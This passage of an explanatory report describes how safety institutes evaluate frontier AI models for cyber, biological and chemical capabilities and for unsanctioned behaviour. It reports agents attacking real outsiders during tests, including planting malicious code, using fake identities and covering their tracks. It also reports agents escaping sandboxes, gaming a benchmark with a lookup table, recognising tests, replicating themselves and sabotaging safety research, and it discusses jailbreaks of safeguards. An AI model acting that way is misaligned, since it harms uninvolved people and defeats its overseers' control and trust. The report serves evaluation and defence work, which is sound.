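However, the measure is becoming harder to use. The human times are experts' estimates, and nobody may have timed a person on the longest tasks. Testers also need tasks that the model mostly fails, because otherwise they can't find the point at which its success rate drops to half. Mythos Preview already succeeded at most attempts on AISI's hardest level, so its horizon probably lies beyond the longest tasks in the suite, and any figure for it is partly extrapolation. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on a 20-hour cyber range, which suggests a horizon of roughly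 20 hours, but one range is weak evidence.

### Computing budget and scaffold

A score also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. Models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers limit the tokens in each attempt. In its April tests, AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for the easier narrow tasks, 50 million for practitioner and expert tasks, and 100 million for a run on a range. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones under that limit, but it was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

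Newer models gain more from a high token limit. On The Last Ones, GPT-4o soon stopped making progress, while the newest models advanced steeply after the first million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Testing with a low limit therefore underestimates new models more than old ones, and makes progress look slower than it is. In its 2026 study *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that raising the limit changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve, and how fast frontier models appeared to improve.

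Raising the token limit only for new models can also mislead, because some of the apparent progress will come from the extra tokens. The tester has to run the older models again with the new limit, or at least publish how success rises with tokens for each model. AISI did a similar check in its work on open-weight models, repeating its comparison of open and closed models with 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million. Each open model still matched the same closed models.

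The scaffold around the model has a similar effect. AISI spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold for cyber tasks. Its researchers rewrote the model's instructions, improved the tool it uses to run commands, and redesigned the agent for longer tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points without any change to the model itself. The new scaffold also needed only about 13% of the tokens that the old one used to reach a 25% success rate, so an attacker using it could make seven or eight attempts with the tokens previously needed for one.

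AISI reported these gains on its development set, the tasks it keeps for such tuning, so they might be smaller on new tasks. They may also shrink as models improve. In software engineering, the advantage of the best externally built scaffolds over simple ones was largest in late 2024 and had narrowed by AISI's most recent testing in 2025. AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds now mattered less or the benchmark had become too easy to show the difference.

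Models given the same token limit can cost very different amounts to run. According to AISI, a run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. About 70 DeepSeek runs therefore cost as much as one Opus run. Extra runs don't help if the model gets stuck at the same place every time, but they could matter a lot on tasks that it solves occasionally.

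### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two comparisons give the estimated lag of four to seven months.

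The estimate from the ranges is weaker because AISI has few ranges and many narrow tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro's results depended heavily on the choice of test. On the narrow tasks, it matched a closed model that was five months older, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier of cyber ability even when it was new.

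In July 2026 AISI also published a joint assessment with the American centre, then called CAISI, of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their preliminary finding was that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The developer had said it would release the weights at the end of that month, and AISI planned to then run the same tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2.

Two American-made models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, could complete Zero Energy by the end of 2026. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months, one would be able to do the same in the first half of 2027. But AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the recent large jumps by closed ones, so this date is only a planning assumption.

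Attackers can already use less capable models. In November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined ready-made scaffolds, built for testing defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC added that they were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new abilities. The attacks were faster and cheaper, which a test of the hardest task a model can do would not reveal.

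### What a range leaves out

The Last Ones had no defenders trying to stop the model, little of the software that companies use to detect intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. Zero Energy had much better security, but still had no team watching the network.

The risk implied by a model's success rate depends on whether anyone is defending the network. If a model succeeds in 3 runs out of 10 and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of getting through at least once. But on a network with an alert security team, the first clumsy attempt might lead the team to cut off the attacker's access, preventing the other four. The model's ability to avoid detection could then matter more than how often it succeeds.

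The limited evidence on this point is less alarming than the range results. In Irregular's tests of avoiding detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was barely better at this skill, which Zero Energy doesn't require. Irregular still thought that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI said in April that it planned ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack, which would be a much better test of whether a well-run organisation is in danger.

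More realistic cyber ranges can be less safe to run. OpenAI disclosed that its models had exceeded their intended limits and reached the public internet during external cyber tests, including one on an AISI range with internet access.

A simulated network also contains nothing worth stealing. Taking over 20 practice machines takes the same skill whether they represent a hospital or a furniture shop, but the real-world harm would be very different, depending on who wanted to attack, what they could gain or destroy, and how quickly the victim could recover. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts how sceptics have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is a fair objection to treating a score on a simulated network as a forecast of damage. It is weaker as evidence that the ability is harmless,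 because public versions have safeguards and attackers need time to adopt new tools.

Cost affects which targets are worth attacking. A criminal who has to pay a skilled person for 20 hours of work will choose victims who can pay a large ransom. If an attack costs $50 in computing, a small firm that can pay only a small ransom may be worth attacking too.

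## Testing whether a model helps with biological and chemical weapons

On a cyber range, testers can let a model carry out a whole attack on machines they own, but they cannot run an equivalent test for a biological or chemical weapon. Instead, they measure abilities that someone making such a weapon would need, and infer the danger from them. Their evidence comes from question sets, written laboratory protocols, troubleshooting problems, and studies of people working with and without a model, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

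*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends asking what the testers measured to get any such result, and which claims that measurement supports. A high score on a question set, for example, supports a claim about a model's knowledge. It takes several more steps to reach a claim about what a person with that model could do in a laboratory.

### Question sets and expert baselines

In December 2025 AISI published results from two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one on biology and one on chemistry. The questions cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. AISI developed them privately, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training.

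To get an expert baseline, AISI gave the questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biology baseline at the start of 2024. By late 2025, the best models were 60% above it in relative terms, which means they scored about 61% of the available marks (38% × 1.6).

The experts scored low partly because AISI wrote difficult questions. The questions also cover many subjects, and a specialist in one area of biology may know little about another. AISI counted four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience, and someone with that background may never have done the relevant laboratory work. "Better than PhD-level experts" fairly describes the scores, but it doesn't mean that a model knows more than specialists do about their own subjects.

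### Protocols and troubleshooting

A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing one is a harder test than answering questions, because a single missing step can make the whole plan fail. AISI asks models to write protocols for procedures that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and two grading models score the results on a ten-point feasibility rubric. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work.

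AISI checked the rubric by having selected protocols carried out in a real laboratory. This is expensive, but without it the scores would only show how one AI system grades another's writing. The check is most informative if the laboratory also tries low-scoring protocols, since a rubric that gives workable protocols low scores would make a model look safer than it is. AISI first saw models write feasible protocols in late 2024.

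Inexperienced people make mistakes even with a good protocol, so AISI also tests troubleshooting. On these questions, experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024. By the end of 2025, every frontier model that AISI tested could beat them. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts' in relative terms, which is a little over 80% of the marks if the biology baseline is used.

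A novice may not know how to describe a problem in words, so AISI added questions that combine a photograph with the kind of text a novice might write. Models did much worse than experts on these questions until mid-2025, when the models overtook the experts. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a similar comparison, in which AI agents matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures but had mixed results on tasks that needed biological creativity.

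### What 4.7 times the odds means

Unlike these tests, uplift studies involve people using the model. In one, AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a protocol for viral recovery, which means producing a virus from its genetic material. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9.

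Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. AISI's report gives the odds ratio without the two groups' success rates, so a reader has to assume a rate for the internet group to find out what the ratio means in practice. Suppose that 20% of that group succeeded:

- The internet group's odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
- The model group's odds are 4.7 times as high, or 1.175.
- Odds of 1.175 correspond to a probability of 1.175 ÷ 2.175, or about 54%.

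On this assumption, the model raises the success rate from 20% to 54%, which is 2.7 times as high. The confidence interval for the higher rate is 41% to 66%.

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the result as "almost five times more likely". With a base rate of 20%, that would mean a success rate of about 94%. The wording would be close to correct if very few people in the internet group succeeded, since a 2% success rate, for example, would rise to about 9%. Officials given an odds ratio should therefore also ask for the two success rates, because a rise from 2% to 9% could call for a different response than a rise from 20% to 54%.

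### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, the largest public test of whether models help novices do the laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 had access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

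Participants received goals but no protocols and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

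Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, which involved keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

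The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted it on parts of the design, but it had no authority over the trial. Advance registration and blind assessment also limited how much any funder could influence the result.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious explanation is that AISI's volunteers had to write a protocol while the trial's participants had to do the work. Another study of on-screen tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, agrees with AISI's result. It compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. According to Scale AI, which took part in the study, novices with a model consistently outperformed those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several sets.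 Laboratory work also requires things that text conveys badly, such as a feel for the equipment. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

But a lack of hands-on skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. It looked at a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a screen. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened during the lab work.

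The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The 29 may have been more careful or able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the right materials. Still, about half of those who attempted the task had failed before hands-on skill could matter, and the models had often given them wrong advice.

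The choice of models does not explain the disagreement well. The trial started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 only became available about two weeks before the end. AISI's report covered models released up to October 2025, so its volunteers cannot have used much newer ones. The models' age matters more when using the trial to judge current risk. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly worded questions better. They think a trial with newer models could find more uplift.

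Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Only nine of the 153 participants did, which left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. A benefit as large as the one AISI found would have been harder to miss. If a model had multiplied the odds of completion by 4.7, about 25% of the model group would have finished, or 19 people instead of four. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models helped people less with completing the work than with writing a plan, but weak evidence that they didn't help with completing it at all.

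The result also depends on which outcome is measured. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the model group succeeded at 21 of them. Someone with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into completed tasks. However, the trial's main outcome was completion, and an evaluator who checks enough other outcomes will usually find one that favours the model. That is a reason to give the step-by-step results less weight until another trial repeats them.

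AISI's own laboratory studies, which it has described only briefly, add a little support for real-world uplift. AISI reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But motivated people may both ask more questions and work more carefully, which would produce the same pattern even if the model's answers were useless. In the trial, heavier use did not predict success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to test this.

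Neither study reproduces a real attempt to make a weapon. The trial's participants had the advantages of a fully equipped laboratory and not having to obtain materials secretly, but they had no help from other people and could not study outside the sessions. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is about the same gap between what biosecurity evaluations measure and real-world risk.

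### DualChem

There is less public evidence on chemistry. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions on laboratory chemistry. It is Scale's first test from a research agreement with the American centre, CAISSI. The government chose chemistry as the subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Government experts also helped decide what the questions should cover. Like AISI, Scale keeps its questions private.

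*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports how more than 30 models scored on dual-use questions, where the same answer could help a legitimate chemist or someone who intends harm. The models averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%. People with a bachelor's degree in chemistry scored about 32% without a model and 48% with one.

The graduates already had training, so the result is weak evidence about complete novices. It also measures how well they answered questions, not how well they did laboratory work. If they had no web search when they worked alone, a search engine might have given them some of the 16-point gain. A government that wants to know the marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing tools already make possible, needs a comparison group with those tools.

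The odds ratios in this table put the human studies on one scale, but the tasks differ too much to rank the studies. The last three ratios are calculated from the percentages beside them.

| Study | Participants | Task | Without a model | With a model | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | People without a scientific background | Write a feasible protocol | Not given | Not given | 4.7 |
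| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Hong and colleagues | Novices | Complete the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| Sehwag | Chemistry graduates | Answer dual-use questions | About 32% | About 48% | About 2.0 |

DualChem also tests whether models recognise a risky question. They often did, but usually answered it anyway. Answering may be reasonable, because most people who ask an ambiguous chemistry question have a good reason. More worryingly, the models' refusals didn't follow the balance of risk and benefit. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected more refusals where a model identified high risk and low benefit, but did not find them. The models' danger ratings also agreed only weakly with the experts'.

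### Whether an agent can rebuild a biological AI tool

Biologists use specialised AI tools, trained on biological or chemical data, to design proteins and other molecules. The Frontier Model Forum warned in July 2026 that a general-purpose agent combined with such a tool may have abilities that don't show up when testers examine either one alone.

Some developers keep a tool's code and trained parameters private to protect their business or to control who can use it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that AISI ran its latest test because this control may fail if an agent can reconstruct a private tool from public information.

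*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four coding agents, which write and run their own software, could rebuild three tools. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. Each attempt had 12 hours on one graphics processor, suitable training data, no internet access, and either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. The researchers then tested one function of the rebuilt tool and reported its score as a percentage of the original's.

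All four agents matched the simplest tool, a private one for designing molecules, with average scores between 99% and 102%. This test measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they would do anything useful. On ProteinMPNN, a public tool that designs protein sequences to fit a given shape, Opus 5 averaged 109.5% with the full paper and 101% with only the abstract. It had concentrated on the one score that counted, and the researchers don't think it built a better tool.

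No agent clearly rebuilt the most complex tool, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores averaged about 100%, but it had made a lookup table of known proteins instead of a tool that generates new ones. The researchers knew this only because they compared its output with existing structures. A tester who looked only at the score would have reported a success. The failures are also hard to interpret, because the original developers' training code scored 0% under the same limits, so 12 hours on one processor may be too little.

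An agent may also have remembered a public tool from its training instead of working out how to build it. A second model read the records of all 72 attempts and found signs of this in 17 of the 24 on ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of the 24 on the private tool. The private tool is therefore a better test of whether an agent can rebuild a tool from a description, though it was also the easiest to rebuild.

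An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, so an attacker could afford to make many and keep the best. Withholding details of the method may not help much, because on ProteinMPNN, agents with only the abstract averaged 84.5%, against 92.2% with the full paper. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that developers look into controlling the data instead. They gave their agents ready-made training data, so the study doesn't show how well an agent would do if it had to find or produce its own.

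## Testing whether a model acts outside its instructions

In the cyber and biology tests, a model tries to do what the tester asks. Institutes also test whether a model does things that nobody asked for or allowed, such as attacking a computer unrelated to its task. The results matter most for the danger of AI systems escaping human control, because to escape, a model would need both the ability to get away from the people running it and a tendency to act without their permission.

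### Why tendency is harder to measure than ability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a model's success on a task as a lower bound on its capabilities, because the model can do at least that much and perhaps more. Testers can therefore give the model every advantage, including better tools and explicit instructions to try, and a success still shows that it can do the task.

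To measure how often a model acts outside its instructions, testers have to avoid prompting it to do so. A model that misbehaves because the tester told it to is following instructions, and even a hint can spoil the result. They build a situation in which an unsanctioned action would be useful, let the model work, and count how often it takes that action. The resulting rate applies only to that situation, and could be very different with an easier task or clearer instructions. Nobody has a full list of the situations a model will face once millions of people use it.

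Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does nothing wrong in 300 independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a model that carries out 100,000 long tasks a day would misbehave 1,000 times a day.

The tester also has to decide which actions count as outside the instructions, since instructions never cover everything and people want agents to show some initiative. An agent that downloads a free tool nobody mentioned is probably being helpful, but one that uses a stranger's account to get the same tool is not. Two reasonable testers could classify the cases in between differently and report different rates for the same model.

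### RepliBench

AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure whether a model has the skills it would need to copy itself to other computers. These include getting hold of its own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on a new machine and keeping itself running there. On 11 of the RepliBench tasks, models' success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025.

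AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of self-replication, and an average of 60% does not mean that a model could copy itself in 60% of attempts. As on a cyber range, a model may do well on single steps and still rarely complete the whole chain, and it would never succeed if it always failed at one essential step. But the figure is also more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to what they can do now.

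AISI also said in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves. This finding is about tendency, but a model that rarely succeeded when asked to copy itself would have had few ways to show that tendency.

### Sabotage and surroundings

AISI published two pieces of work in April 2026 on how models tend to behave. One updated AISI's methods for testing whether recent frontier models would sabotage AI safety research. Such sabotage is worrying because developers now use AI agents for some of that research, and an agent that quietly did it badly could weaken the checks on later models.

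The other developed methods for finding out how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour, particularly when and why it acts against its user's intentions. Knowing this is more useful to a developer than knowing a single rate of misbehaviour. For example, if a model oversteps only when its task seems impossible, the developer can train it to report failure, and its customers can avoid giving it impossible tasks. Later in the year, AISI found that adding one sentence to a model's instructions could change its behaviour dramatically.

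### Attacks on real people during a test

In July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI incidentally obtained evidence about models' tendency to act outside their instructions. It ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times in total. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations.

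The agents had not broken out of their test environment. Following common practice, AISI had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

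Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, were affected. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. A model with exactly the same tendency as Mythos 5 would complete nine runs without an incident about one time in eight, so the absence of incidents is weak evidence that these models are less prone to such actions. The runs also weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and public messages that later agents found and used.

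AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when its general monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI overstated its control when it described the setting as a "controlled evaluation", because it controlled the practice network but not what the agents did to people outside it.

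The agents overstepped partly because the task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend. AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

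### What AISI paused and changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that it could resume most of its testing that week. The NCSC had supported the work, which involved three changes:

- AISI tightened its control of internet access. Its other evaluations already had detailed network controls, and a team that wants internet access for a cyber test now has to justify it.
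- It introduced monitoring that follows a test as it runs and can flag or block an action outside the agent's task.
- It revised the design of its tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. It had also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

Other evaluators besides AISI also needed such changes. Anthropic found four incidents in cyber evaluations that had internet access because of a misconfiguration. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes agents from another outside evaluation probing Epoch AI's site in October.

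### Simulations with GPT-6 Astra and other models

AISI could not repeat the July test on real people, so it built a simulation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave agents a difficult cyber challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be accidental. Another AI model generated the response to each command, so nothing the agent did reached a real system. The researchers counted how often the agent tried a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target relies on.

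GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which was tested in a smaller set of scenarios, never did. These figures are not estimates of how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to bring out the behaviour and switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of it.

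The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs under the original instructions, which listed the parts of the network that were in scope. When the researchers added "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs (8%). Any tester or customer can easily add such a sentence, but 8% is still far too high for an agent connected to the real internet.

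In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. The reply was always the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs the model treated this as permission. A person might read the reply that way too, but the model sometimes went ahead after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated, so it had reason to doubt that anyone had agreed.

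In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported results in October for eight models on 100 scenarios. They also looked at the models' written reasoning in runs where the model did not complete an attack.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
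| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected or met some practical difficulty, so a more capable model with the same tendency might have carried on. Low scores for misbehaviour, including the zeros here, can therefore reflect a lack of ability, and they may rise as models improve even if their tendencies stay the same.

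Opus 5.5's result of zero looks better, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result may be too high because, in 89% of its runs, it stated in its reasoning that the responses to its commands were fabricated, and it might be more careful with a target it took to be real.

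### Whether Mythos 5 knew the people were real

During the July incident, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, better information should have stopped the attack. AISI (2026) investigated this separately from its own security failures, because a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves.

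When a long task outgrows an agent's context window, the agent writes a summary of its own work. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and removed the misleading words, such as "persona". They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. In some trials they let the model continue its task in a simulation, and in others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

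With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking or preparing to attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 additions. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

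This is probably the investigation's most useful result for testers. Asking a model what it should do is much easier than running it through a long task, but testers who relied on Mythos 5's answers would have missed the problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it carry on with its task. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all in support of the view that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers have such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

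Another possible explanation is that a model that has spent much of its training in artificial exercises might take everything for an exercise, whether or not this helps with the task. The researchers have some evidence against this, since Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, without good grounds. A better test would be a task that is easier to complete if the person is real. Motivated reasoning should then make the model more likely to call the person real, while a habit of assuming simulation should not. The researchers also suspect that training rewarded task completion too strongly, but they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and that they lack details of how the developers trained the models.

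They recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning describes its surroundings as simulated. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5's reasoning described real people as simulated.

### What an offline test cannot show

The simplest way to protect outsiders is to disconnect the test from the internet. Instructions are not a substitute, as the 4 runs in 49 and 3 in 25 show. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limiting an agent's permissions, giving it passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown.

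Disconnecting an agent from the internet makes a test of its ability less realistic. An offline agent can't look up a newly published flaw or download a specialised tool, as a real attacker's agent could, so its score may be too low. Testers can make up for much of this by putting copies of tools and documents on the practice network or by allowing connections to a few approved sites, but they have to guess in advance what the agent will need.

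The loss is greater for tests of what a model tends to do. If an agent has no way to contact strangers, its failure to contact any is not evidence of restraint. Testers can count blocked attempts, but the agent may give up after one, and they won't learn what it would have done next. A simulated internet lets them follow the agent further, as AISI did in September. But the simulation contains mistakes that a capable model may notice, and it covers only what its designers thought of. AISI wrote its scenarios after learning from the July incident what to look for. The live test had revealed behaviour that AISI did not expect, including agents using what earlier agents had left for them.

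An offline environment may also be less secure than it looks. AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and reported in April 2026 that, despite countermeasures, the agent had identified AISI by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes a move to offline training and testing. When OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

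None of this justifies returning to open internet access, because the people the agents approached in July had not agreed to take part. Testers could instead pay people to play the outsiders on a private copy of a code-sharing site. The agents would then face real human reactions, including suspicion and mistakes, which a simulator may imitate badly. Each run would cost far more than a simulation, so this method would suit a few promising or worrying scenarios better than a set of 100.

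## Testing safeguards and getting weaknesses fixed

When a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, the developer usually can't just remove it, because the same knowledge of viruses or software is useful to doctors and programmers. Most developers leave the ability in place and add safeguards to prevent misuse. Institutes test those safeguards by attacking them, then tell the developer which attacks succeeded.

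### From a written requirement to a second test

Testing safeguards starts with a statement of what they must prevent. The statement needs to be specific, because experts can test whether a member of the public can get useful answers to a particular set of harmful questions, but not whether a model is "safe". It should also cover what the model must still answer, since a model that refused every question about biology would be secure but useless. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts for measuring how many hazardous prompts a model refuses and how many harmless ones it answers.

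Experts then pose as attackers. An attack that gets past a model's safeguards is a jailbreak, and one that works across a range of harmful requests is a universal jailbreak. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks that produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Accuracy matters because an attack can also make a model's answers too inaccurate to be useful.

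Testers report a working jailbreak to the developer privately, because anyone who read a public account could use it until the developer fixed the flaw. Researchers have long reported flaws in ordinary software this way, and in September 2025 AISI and the NCSC explored how far the practice could apply to AI safeguards. AI is easier to fix in one respect, since developers can update a model on their own servers for every user at once. But a jailbreak is often one of many similar attacks, and blocking the reported one may leave the others working. Software researchers also often set a deadline after which they publish the flaw, which puts pressure on a slow company. An institute can put less pressure on a developer, because it can hardly publish a way to get help with a biological weapon.

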